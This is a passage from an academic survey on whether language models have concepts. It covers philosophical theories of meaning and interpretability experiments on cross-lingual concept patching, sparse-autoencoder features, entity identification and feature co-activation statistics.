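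The two kinds of structure can differ, so the question is testable. For example, Canberra is Australia's capital, but people may well mention Australia more often with Sydney. Williams proposes shifting a model's activations closer either to the real pairs of countries and capitals or to the most frequent pairs of words, and seeing which shift improves its performance more. What counts as improvement depends on how the model was trained. If it learned only from text, improvement means more accurate predictions of text. If people also rated it for truthfulness, improvement means truer answers. A structural theory that requires exploitation therefore still needs a history, in this case the model's training, to define success, so it is less of a rival to teleosemantics than it first appears.

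The closest existing experiment is by Chen and colleagues (2023), who trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models. When they pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates, the models became worse at naming the country a city is in. Pushing towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams points out that both models had learned only to predict text, so truth was the wrong measure of their success, and that the experiment did not compare geography with the statistics of place names.

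### Conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture important parts of meaning, because a concept gets its meaning from its role among a system's internal states. Like holism, this view explains meaning by relations. But a concept's role also includes what the system infers from it, and closeness in activation space may not reflect those inferences.

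The word "and" is the clearest case for the view that inferential role gives a state its meaning. Someone who can infer "it is cold" and "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet", and can also make the reverse inference, seems to have grasped everything that "and" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model could learn such meanings fully from text. Reference also cannot explain why "unicorn" and "dragon" differ in meaning, because neither word refers to anything, but their roles plainly differ.

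For most other words, the same pattern of roles can fit more than one world. A complete and accurate description of our world is equally accurate for a mirror-image world if "left" stands for right, "clockwise" for anticlockwise and so on. Every inference within the description stays the same, so the inferences cannot determine which direction "left" picks out. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that something must connect at least some of the representations to the world more directly.

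Harding describes two ways to add this connection. The first extends a state's role beyond the system to include what causes the state and what it leads the system to do in the world. The second is a two-factor theory, in which role supplies one part of meaning and reference supplies the other. Ellie Pavlick applies a two-factor theory to language models and uses a causal theory to determine reference. Both approaches again raise the question of how text connects a model to the world.

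### What the theories take for granted

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that the major theories explain what a state represents in a system that already uses some of its states as representations, but not how any system first comes to do so. Wu accepts that natural selection, which teleosemantics relies on, presupposes no content. But teleosemantics applies only to states that the rest of the system uses as guides, and Wu thinks the origin of that use is what needs explaining.

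Wu distinguishes natural information, such as what smoke carries about fire, from statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, and from states that the system uses in a way that depends on what they are about. An embedding is a statistical encoding, and however complex it is, it remains one if the model responds only to its position among other encodings. Wu thinks it is unclear whether language models have anything more than statistical encodings.

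A defender of Harding's approach could reply that we can describe use without mentioning content. In the "waltzes" case, the experimenter only has to change an activation and observe whether the output changes as predicted. This is a fair reply about testing, but a model that relied on a purely statistical encoding of word class might pass the same test. Wu's argument means that a suitable training history may not be enough to establish that a model represents anything in the stronger sense, though it does not show that any of the theories is false.

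### When two states express the same concept

The theories also differ on how finely to distinguish concepts, as Hesperus and Phosphorus, the two names for Venus, make clear.

| Theory | Two states express the same concept if | Hesperus and Phosphorus |
|---|---|---|
| Causal history | Both have the function of carrying information about the same thing | One concept |
| Structural correspondence | Both match the same position in the same outside structure | One on a map of the planets, two on a chart of the morning and evening skies |
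| Conceptual role | Both lead to and follow from the same other states | Two concepts |

On a historical theory, a frog's internal state can mean food rather than small black things, because only the food explains why frogs kept their habit of snapping. The theory cannot distinguish the meanings of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" in this way, because both names refer to Venus, and any benefit from tracking one was a benefit from tracking the other. Yet the names must differ somehow, since "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative.

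Defenders can add a mode of presentation, and the obvious candidate is the internal state itself. The model would then have two states with the same content. But a word's activation differs from one sentence to the next, so "Hesperus" alone has many states. Someone must decide which of these count as the same mode of presentation, and the disputes about directions, regions and dictionaries show how hard that is.

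Role theories have the opposite problem, which holists also face in explaining communication. Suppose two models are identical until further training teaches one of them that Venus has no moons. If every difference in role counts, the models no longer share the concept of Venus, so they cannot disagree about it. A role theorist can reply that only some connections belong to the concept, but then faces Quine's objection that nobody can separate those connections from mere beliefs without circularity. Two-factor theories, which combine reference and role, reduce both problems. The two models can disagree about Venus because they share a reference, while a difference in role separates the concepts of Hesperus and Phosphorus. However, these theories still do not determine how large a difference in role makes a new concept.

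### Features that are not concepts

Even a feature with definite content may not be a concept. The philosopher David Chalmers points out that many features are not concepts in the philosopher's sense, because they are syntactic or concern the model itself. One feature that Grindrod found on "growing", for "-ing" endings, is syntactic. Another, for words that predict "me" or "myself", is closer to an instruction about what the model should write next than to a thought about anyone.

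Such features could still meet all of Harding's criteria. BERT might represent "waltzes" as a noun, use that information and sometimes get it wrong, without having a grammarian's concept of a noun. A grammarian can also wonder whether a word is a noun, explain what nouns are and notice that "noun" is itself one. Representing a property therefore takes less than having a concept of it, so a list of a model's features would be a list of its concepts only if researchers first removed the features for properties the model has no concept of.

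The features that remain may not correspond to human concepts either. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents could be partly or wholly alien, because training rewards distinctions that help with prediction, and people may have no use for some of them. An English label for such a feature would be at best a rough translation, even if the feature had a definite content.

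## Whether one representation serves a concept across wordings and languages

"Mill" in English, "molino" in Spanish and "moulin" in French can name the same kind of building. If a language model has a single concept for it, the three words should produce the same internal state, or at least states that largely overlap. "Bank" should produce two states, one for each of its senses.

If each concept is a direction with its own meaning, as an atomist would say, words from several languages could share that direction. Holists expect a looser match, because the words have different neighbours in each language. An identical state for "sheep" and "mouton" would leave out the difference in value that Saussure saw between them.

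### Moving a concept between translations

The most direct test is concept patching, which Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, introduced. Patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, illustrate the method with a mill and a skirt:

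1. The researchers show the model five Spanish words with their English translations, followed by "molino". They record the activation at the last token of "molino", at a chosen layer and at every later layer.
2. They repeat this for "mill" with other pairs of languages, such as Polish and Russian, and average the activations layer by layer.
3. They ask the model to translate a different word, the Estonian "seelik" (skirt), into French.
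4. During that translation, they replace the activations at the last token of "seelik" with the averages.
5. They check which French word comes out.

If the patch has no effect, the model outputs "jupe", French for "skirt". If the model outputs "moulin", French for "mill", the concept came from the patch and the language from the prompt.

The averaging is there to rule out a rival explanation. Dumas and colleagues began without it, using Meta's Llama 2 7B. They took the final activation of a prompt that translated "book" from German into Italian and copied it into a prompt that translated "lemon" from French into Chinese:

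| Layer of the copied activation | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Limone" (lemon in Italian) |
| 17 to 31 | "Libro" (book in Italian) |

The model therefore determines the output language a few layers before it determines the concept. This could mean that the model represents language and concept separately, or that it has a specifically German concept of a book, which it turns into an Italian word through a mechanism specific to that pair of languages.

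On the first account, the activation for a word is roughly a sum:

z = z(mill) + z(language)

On the first account, averaging over k languages keeps the "mill" part at full strength and blends only the language parts. On the second account, the activations have no common part. The average then contains each language's version of the concept at only 1/k of its strength, so translation should get worse.

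The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability when the patched representation was averaged over five language pairs than when it came from a single pair. Averaging over different prompts in the same language pair did not help, so noise reduction alone does not explain the gain. Dumas and colleagues found the same pattern in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. When they inserted an averaged representation into a prompt that asked for a definition, the model defined the concept about as well as when it saw the word itself, or slightly better.

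This is strong evidence that the states for translations share a large component, but not that they are identical. One of the five source words was in Chinese, the language of the answer, which makes the test a little easier to pass. Dumas and colleagues used only simple concepts that can be pictured, not words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. They accept that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways.

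### When shared concepts form

Körner and colleagues applied the test to EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, at 26 stages of its training. They used 256 pairs of nouns and averaged each concept over up to 42 language pairs, excluding English and both languages of the target translation. They also required the whole word to be right, because "organ" and "organizer" may start with the same token.

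They tested whether a model first forms separate concepts for each language and merges them later, and found little sign that it does. From early in training, and for most pairs of languages, patching in a concept produced the right word at least about as often as asking the model for the translation directly. As a control, they took patches from a task in which the model only had to copy English words. Early in training, these patches worked best when the answer was in English, but they did no better than the multilingual averages when it was in Chinese or Russian. However, the 26 training stages they tested cover 4 trillion tokens, an average of about 150 billion tokens apart, so a short period of separate concepts could have ended before the first stage.

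The sharing was also uneven. Patching helped most when the answer was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. It failed more often for rare words. Native speakers who checked the wrong answers found more near misses, such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt", than unrelated words. A patch can therefore transfer the general category without the exact concept.

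Körner and colleagues warn that a higher score does not always mean a better translation. The French "avocat" means both "avocado" and "lawyer". The model translated it as "avocado" without a patch and as "attorney", the answer in the dataset, with one. The patch was an average from other languages, many of which have separate words for the fruit and the profession, so it contained only one sense. The model also copied the French "tour" unchanged without a patch and wrote "tower" with one. Part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues measured could have the same cause. Their argument still holds, because if each language had separate concepts, patching in the average should have made the translations worse.

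The scoring also marks some correct answers wrong. For example, the dataset gives "wife" as the translation of "femme", so the equally good answer "woman" counts as an error. Both studies cover only nouns in one-word translations, so they provide little evidence about how a model represents verbs or the meaning of a sentence.

Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026), in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, used patching in November 2026 to compare ways of training. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on English and one other language. Some models saw only ordinary documents. Others also saw one-sentence summaries of the English documents in the other language, either as separate documents or placed directly before the English originals. The figures show how often a patch produced the intended word, averaged over patches that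 began in the first 15 of 24 layers:

| Direction | No summaries | Separate summaries | Summaries before originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese to English | 39.8% | 37.2% | 58.8% |
| English to Japanese | 18.6% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| Hindi to English | 52.7% | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| English to Hindi | 36.3% | 24.1% | 46.4% |
| Bengali to English | 37.3% | 29.7% | 46.1% |
| English to Bengali | 5.4% | 1.3% | 15.4% |

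The models in the last two columns were trained on the same texts and differed only in whether each summary was placed next to its source. Placing them together raised the rate in all six directions, so how much a model shares concepts across languages depends on how its training text links the languages, not just on how much text it has in each.

The rates are less informative about whether any one model has shared concepts. Wang and colleagues patched in a single word's activation, not an average, and took it from the same language as the word it replaced. A model with a separate mechanism for translating Japanese into English could therefore pass without shared concepts. A model could also fail despite having a shared concept, for example because it is poor at producing words in the target language. In the best Japanese model, the rate was 58.8 percent into English but 31.4 percent into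 Japanese, possibly because the model is worse at producing Japanese words.

### Features for several languages and for one

Patching moves whole activations, so it cannot identify which parts the languages share. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for these parts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a relative of the SAE that replaces the model's MLPs with 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to each answer.

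They identified 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. The features fell into three groups, for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to (small) and the output language. The researchers could change each group separately:

- Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt gave a synonym of "small" in each language.
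- Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from English, gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- Replacing the features for one language with those for another changed the language of the answer.

This is better evidence than a label that mentions several languages, because features from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. But the synonym features had to be about four times their normal strength to take effect. Only 10 of the 27 features were among the most influential in all three languages, so the three computations overlap but are not the same.

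Lindsey and colleagues also measured the overlap on paragraphs about many topics and their translations. For the sets of features A and B that were active on the two versions, they computed

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two translations of a paragraph each activate 100 features and share 50, the overlap is 50 of the 150 distinct features, or one third. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers, where the model takes in and produces particular words. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages that do not share an alphabet. The measure counts a feature as shared if it is active anywhere in both paragraphs, so it could reflect a common topic more than a common concept for each word.

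The multilingual features for "large" still had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. The French and Chinese words depended more on additional features for the output language. The researchers describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation.

Not every model shares concepts across languages. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (October 2026) extracted curved concepts instead of single directions and compared how strongly they were active on English sentences and their Mandarin translations. In GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, activations overlapped almost no more for translations than for mismatched sentences, but in multilingual Llama and Qwen models they overlapped clearly more. Together with the results on pairing, this suggests that shared concepts come from the training data, not from the architecture alone.

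Other features belong to a single language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10 percent of that language's tokens, in at least 98 percent of its examples, and less than half as often in each of 14 other languages. Only 540 features qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were more common in the early and middle layers.

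When the researchers suppressed the features of one language, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, while its predictions in other languages changed much less. Strengthening those features could switch the output to that language, although strong steering often made the text incoherent.

These features do not show that the model has a separate concept of a mill for each language. The search required a feature to be active on at least a tenth of a language's tokens, which is far too often for a concept like "mill", so it was bound to find features for grammar, style or the language as a whole. Andrylie and colleagues do report Korean features for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But the labels come from the texts on which a feature is most active, so they probably describe only a small part of what the feature responds to. One "Japanese" feature was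 strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

### The same thing in words, drawings and scenes

A drawing in code has less in common with a prose description than a translation of that description does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2025) described preliminary work on faces drawn with keyboard characters and in SVG, a format that specifies shapes as lines of code. After removing all comments from the code, the researchers found that one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on the eyes in both kinds of drawing and on descriptions of eyes in several languages.

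The feature responded to shapes only in context. An "@" activated it only after earlier lines had begun to form a head, and a small circle only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes above the face in the code, the activation disappeared. The model's features could also activate on the wrong part of a drawing for understandable reasons. After the researchers moved the curves of a dog's mouth away from its eyes, a feature for mouths was most active on the dog's red collar.

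To test whether such features also affect what a model draws, the researchers chose features by their activity on plain sentences, then steered the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 with them as it drew a face. Reducing a "smile" feature partway straightened the mouth, and reducing it further produced a frown. Because they had chosen the feature using prose, its effect on the drawing is good evidence that the model uses it for both.

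However, steering worked best with features that make a word such as "smile" more likely to come next, and less well with features that respond to a smile already in the text. What looks like one concept across text and drawings may therefore be at least two features, one for recognising the thing and one for producing it. Anyone who claims that the model has a single concept of a smile would have to explain what unites these features.

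A direction found in one setting can also fail to carry over to another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this in October 2026 on 46 models that turn images into vectors. They are not language models, but the question is the same. The researchers used pictures of handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered objects. For each kind of picture, they matched images of two with similar images of three and averaged the differences between their vectors:

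v = average of [f(three) − f(two)]

They then computed the cosine similarity between v from one kind of picture and the individual differences in another. If the model had one direction for going from two to three, the similarity would be high everywhere. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Within one kind of picture | Between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled images | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.05 or less |
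| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| SigLIP | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.17 to 0.54 |

The first model's directions for "one more finger" and "the next digit" have almost nothing in common. Across all 46 models, the step from two to three had a consistent direction within every kind of picture, but it carried over to another kind in only 47 percent of cases. The step from dog to horse carried over in 99 percent of cases, probably because a horse has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, whereas three fingers look nothing like the digit 3.

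CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions. A caption can contain the word "three" whatever the picture looks like, which may have helped to align the directions, although Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. Language models constantly get such links from their text. Even so, the result suggests that a direction for honesty or danger found in one type of text could be perfectly consistent there and still miss the same property in other types.

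### One word with several senses

A representation that follows meaning must also separate different meanings of the same word, as the middle layers did for "bank" and "mouse" in Scott and colleagues' experiment. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem with names, such as "Georgia", which is both a country and a US state. Names are easier to label because each use refers to a definite person, place or organisation.

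They gave five models each sentence twice and recorded the name's activations the second time, when the model had already read any clues that come after the name. For each person or place, they drew a cluster around the average of its activations. Purity is the share of the cluster that belongs to that entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's mentions that fall inside the cluster. If a text mentions Joe Biden 10 times and the cluster contains 12 points, 8 of them mentions of Biden, purity is 8/12, or 0.67, and inverse purity is 8/10, or 0.8. The final score is their harmonic mean, here 0.73.

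For ambiguous names, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 across a range of difficulty. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at the start of the network to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. The two meanings of "Georgia" were mixed together at first but clearly separate by then. So the model resolves this kind of ambiguity early, once attention has brought in the context.

It is less certain that SAE features follow this separation. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested whether features distinguish the meanings of a word, and found that deeper layers and attention both helped them do so. But SAEs that did better by the usual standard, more accurate reconstruction from fewer active features, were not necessarily better at separating senses. This is unsurprising, because an SAE can lower its loss with a single feature for the word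 "bank" if the word itself accounts for most of the activation. Grindrod's "grow" feature likewise followed the word more than its sense. An ambiguous word can also activate features for more than one sense at once.

A missing dictionary feature for a sense is therefore weak evidence that the model confuses the two senses. The model's activations may still differ clearly between them.

### Two names for one thing

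In the opposite case, which Frege described, two expressions refer to one thing. *From Form(s) to Meaning* reported an early test of this that looked only at behaviour. It asked GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, to paraphrase or translate a question, then compared the model's answers to the two versions. Because the model produced the second version itself, it should have treated both as having the same meaning. Answers could be consistent even when wrong, as when the model named Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German.

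GPT-3.5 often changed its answer when a question was reworded or translated. On questions about Olympic downhill medals, it gave the same answer to an English question and its paraphrase 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent when it got the identical question twice. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, it gave the same answer in English and German only 51.2 percent of the time.

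These figures are mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. Answers are also only indirect evidence about representations. A model that learned the right answer separately in English and German could be perfectly consistent without a shared representation. A model could also have a shared representation but make mistakes when turning it into words.

Sakata and colleagues compared models' internal states for mentions of entities, including some with several names, such as a New Zealand rugby team that appears in texts as both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". The models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 at grouping such mentions, well above static word vectors. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.3 to 0.81 by layer 8 and then fell, possibly because later layers prepare the next word. Names with almost no letters in common were harder to group.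 The score was only 0.5 for the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

Different names for one thing tend to produce similar states, but two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about concepts. The names came from real sentences, and sentences about one team mention similar opponents, players and places, so part of the grouping may reflect a shared topic. The researchers also reduced each activation to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to find the dimensions that best separate the entities. Static word vectors reduced the same way did worse, so the labels alone do not explain the result. But Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the discarded ones could still record which name the text used.

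If a model had exactly the same activation for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", it could not represent "Hesperus is Phosphorus" differently from "Hesperus is Hesperus". But it could group the names by reference and still tell them apart if one part of the activation represented the planet and another represented the name. The scores are compatible with either arrangement, so they support a common representation of the referent but don't show whether the model has one concept or two. A sharper test would take pairs of names that the model does not yet know refer to the same thing, tell it that they do, and measure which parts of their activations become more similar.

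Descriptions are harder still, because a description may share no words with the name. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects, each followed by "This object is called", and compared the activation at that point with the activation for the name itself in a sentence without the description. Among 11 candidate names, the right one ranked higher than chance would explain for every model and every type of description.

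Patching gave a more mixed result. Copying the activations for the whole description into another prompt made the right name more likely, but this comes close to giving the model the description again. Copying only the activation before the name had a weak effect halfway through the network. A third method, which inserted the activation into a separate prompt and read off the model's next word, performed near chance. Cárdenas Piepereit claims only that the activations carry information about the name, and makes no claim about their meaning. The model has to produce the name right after "This object is called", so the similarity between the activation there and the name's may arise because that word comes next, whether or not the description and the name share a concept.

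## Whether concepts that occur together are kept apart

When a language model reads "The capital of France is Paris", features for France, Paris and capital cities may all be active on the last word. This co-activation is easy to count but hard to interpret, because it can have several causes. The features may be parts of one concept, like two features that together give a day's position on a circle of weekdays. The text may be ambiguous, so that features for two meanings of a word are active at once. Or the features may represent different things that often occur together, such as doctors and hospitals. Treating the features as separate would split one concept in the first case, and merging them would confuse two concepts in the other cases.

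### Counting co-activation

Suppose features A and B are each active on 100 of 1,000 tokens. If they are unrelated, they should both be active on about 10 tokens by chance. The table compares that case with two others:

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Simple matching | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Usually together | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
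| Almost never together | 1 | 99 | 99 | 801 | 0.80 | 0.01 | −0.10 |

Simple matching is the share of tokens on which two features are both active or both inactive. It is high even for features that almost never occur together, because most features are inactive on most tokens. Jaccard similarity, the ratio that Lindsey and colleagues used to compare translations, leaves out the tokens where neither feature is active. But it rises as features become more common, even if they are unrelated, so two unrelated features that are each active on half the tokens would score 0.33. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables, and it is 0 for unrelated features however common they are.

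Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used these three measures and two others to cluster the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two features as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A clustering algorithm then grouped features that tended to occur together, without using the features' directions.

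With two clusters, one was active mainly on computer code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose cluster split into one for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call the clusters "lobes", after the lobes of the brain, because features in the same cluster also tended to point in similar directions. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence, but the clusters found with phi matched the features' directions best.

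To check that this was not due to chance, they also clustered the features by cosine similarity and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level after shuffling the labels. In a second test, a classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, and did 74 standard deviations better than with random directions.

These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the association is. With about 16,000 features, even a moderate association can be many standard deviations from chance. Random geometry is also a weak baseline, and Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms. A block of 256 tokens is long enough that features for brackets and for variable names will co-occur just because both appear in code. The lobes therefore correspond more closely to kinds of document than to concepts, and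 the researchers chose the number of lobes.

### Combined meanings and open ones

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted two features as co-occurring only if both were active on the same token. They linked features with high Jaccard similarity and removed the weaker links until the network broke into small clusters. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, most features belonged to no cluster. Some pairs occurred together more often than chance would predict, but many occurred together less often. Co-occurrence also fell as the dictionaries grew, which suggests that broad features overlap partly because a small dictionary has too few specific ones.

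One cluster in Gemma was active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It had a feature for "some of" and another for "all of", and their relative strengths tracked quantities in between:

| Active features | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| "Some of" only | "some of" |
| Both, with "some of" stronger | "many of" |
| Both, with "all of" stronger | "almost all of" |
| "All of" only | "all of" |

Here, two features together express a meaning that neither has alone. Someone who read the two labels separately would think the text was about both some and all of the items.

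Knowing a feature's cluster can also change how the feature is interpreted. GPT-2's first layer had seven features for the days of the week and an eighth that seemed to be a second feature for Tuesday. In combination with the others, the eighth marked day tokens with no space before them, such as "Monday" at the start of a line. Its label, based on its strongest activations, would have hidden this role.

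Ambiguity can also activate several features at once. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster for the word "how", with one feature for questions ("How did you guys meet?") and another for degree ("how difficult this issue is"). On phrases such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activation was split between several features. They suggest that this split may represent the model's uncertainty about the meaning. This is plausible because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at "how" it has no access to the later words that would clarify the meaning. It also fits Liu and colleagues' account, in which a feature's strength reflects how probable a concept is given the text.

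Two features can be active together both on "most of" and on a "how" whose reading is undecided, so co-activation alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Adding earlier text that settles the reading could distinguish them. One of the two features should then become inactive on "how", while both should stay active on "most of" because its meaning includes both.

### Direct and indirect links

Two features can also occur together because each is related to a third. Suppose that semicolons and indentation are common in code, but that within code, neither makes the other more likely:

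| | Both | Only semicolons | Only indentation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passages of code | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| 100 other passages | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 passages | 37 | 33 | 33 | 97 |

Phi is 0 among the code passages and 0 among the others, but 0.27 for all of them together. To separate direct links from indirect ones like this, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and give each pattern of activity s a probability

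p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ, called a field, accounts for how often feature i is active in general. The number Jᵢⱼ, called a coupling, is the tendency of features i and j to be active or inactive together once the state of every other feature is known.

With only two features, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln[(both × neither) / (only A × only B)]

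For the first table, this gives a coupling of 0 for the unrelated features, 1.29 for those that usually occur together and −0.63 for those that almost never do. For semicolons and indentation, it gives 0.30 over all 200 passages. If the model also includes a feature for code, the coupling is calculated with that feature held fixed, and it falls to 0.

The sign of a coupling indicates how an SAE has divided up a curved shape. If two features serve as coordinates of the same plane, the SAE uses both for most points, so their coupling is positive. If the SAE has tiled a circle with separate features for Wednesday and Saturday, these are alternative values that rarely occur together, so their coupling is negative. Dilution produces a mixture of signs. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features with strong couplings of either sign.

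Cosine similarity works poorly for grouping features that belong to the same concept. Features for two coordinates of a plane can be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0, and features for opposite sides of a circle can point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on the three most useful features for each of colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to recover the three groups, as did the correlation between the features' strengths. The Ising couplings recovered them clearly, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. With only nine features, the test cannot show that the more complicated method is worth using.

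The method also worked without labelled examples. When applied to a whole dictionary of features for Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups for temperature, colours and political leaning, and an unexpected one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers still regard it as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

These results are compatible with those for the lobes, where direction and co-activation did agree. A feature's direction may be enough to tell whether it belongs to code or to prose, but not which other features form a circle with it.

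The Ising model removes indirect links only if the dictionary has a feature for the common cause. It also keeps direct associations. "Salt" and "pepper" could have a strong positive coupling because people often name them together, although they are not parts of one concept.

### Removing and amplifying groups

Researchers can learn more by changing a co-active group and observing what the model does. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did this in Gemma 2 2B. They built the groups from features in different layers:

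1. For a prompt such as one about China's capital, they kept the five strongest features at each token in each layer.
2. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths rose and fell together across the prompt, with a correlation above 0.9.
3. They dropped features that are active on more than 1 percent of tokens in ordinary text.
4. Each set of features that remained connected was a group.

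Most prompts had two or three groups with large effects on the answer, typically one for the country and one for the relation, such as "capital city". The most influential group for China was the same whether the prompt was about its capital or its currency. When the researchers set the China group to zero and amplified the Nigeria group, the model gave Abuja as the capital of China. When they also replaced the "capital" group with the "language" group, it answered "English", Nigeria's official language.

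They repeated this for ten countries, for translations of 11 words and for changes to eight verbs, such as giving the past tense. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer:

| Task and method | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole groups | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, single features | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translation, whole groups | 75% | 98% | 64% |
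| Verbs, whole groups | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country groups were also specific. Removing one hardly affected answers about other countries or the verbs, and translation accuracy fell only to 93 percent. Removing the verb groups reduced accuracy on the other two tasks more, to 73 and 64 percent.

This is good evidence that the model keeps a country apart from the relation in the prompt, even though both are active together. Deng and colleagues also conclude that a concept is spread across many features, because groups of features work better than single ones. But the residual stream carries information from each layer to the next, so SAEs in neighbouring layers may detect the same thing. Removing one feature would then leave its copies in other layers, and groups would work better even if the concept had only one part.

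The researchers also chose the groups of features partly by hand. For countries, they picked groups whose removal changed the answer in the expected way. This made success in later tests more likely, although those tests used differently worded prompts. The researchers could not have relied on the features' labels, because no feature in the groups for Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some features for "beautiful" had labels about Scotland.

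A group can pick out the wrong property, as happened with the verb "sink". When the researchers tried to replace "break" and "hide" with "sink" in questions about the past tense, the model answered "sought" and "slid". They suspect that the group stood for words beginning with "s". Because "sink" itself begins with "s", the verb and that property always occurred together in the prompts about "sink".

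### Concepts with controlled correlations

Countries and relations are an easy case because any country can appear with any relation. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested harder cases by controlling how often concepts occurred together. They generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. They could then make positive sentences more likely to be about science, for instance.

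When two concepts are highly correlated, a probe meant for one can easily detect the other instead. If two properties are each true of half the sentences, they agree in 75 percent of sentences at a correlation of 0.5 and in 95 percent at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, a probe for positive sentiment could therefore be 95 percent accurate by detecting only whether a sentence is about science.

Mueller and colleagues trained probes and several types of SAE on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. Probes were the most accurate, and remained accurate until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.5. Above that, most methods, including probes, got worse. One type of SAE, the sparse shift autoencoder, stayed stable until the concepts were perfectly correlated, as the theory behind it predicts. In principle, two sentences in which one concept occurs without the other are enough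 to separate them, but most methods needed far more.

The experiment changed only the data for the probes and SAEs, not the language models. It therefore shows when researchers' tools fail to separate two concepts, rather than when a model fails to. A model trained on text in which the concepts were strongly correlated might also fail to separate them, but testing this would require training new models.

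Most SAE features tracked only one of the four concepts, although each concept was spread over at least ten features. By this standard, the SAEs separated the concepts well, but steering with the features was less selective. The researchers set the most influential feature for each concept to five times its usual maximum and measured the effects with probes on the last layer. They then divided the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in the others. For most types of SAE, this ratio averaged only 0.25 to 0.33, so the side effects together were three to four times as large as the intended effect. Some individual features did much better. Because the sum covers several other concepts, the ratio can be low even when each side effect is small, and weaker steering might have caused fewer side effects.

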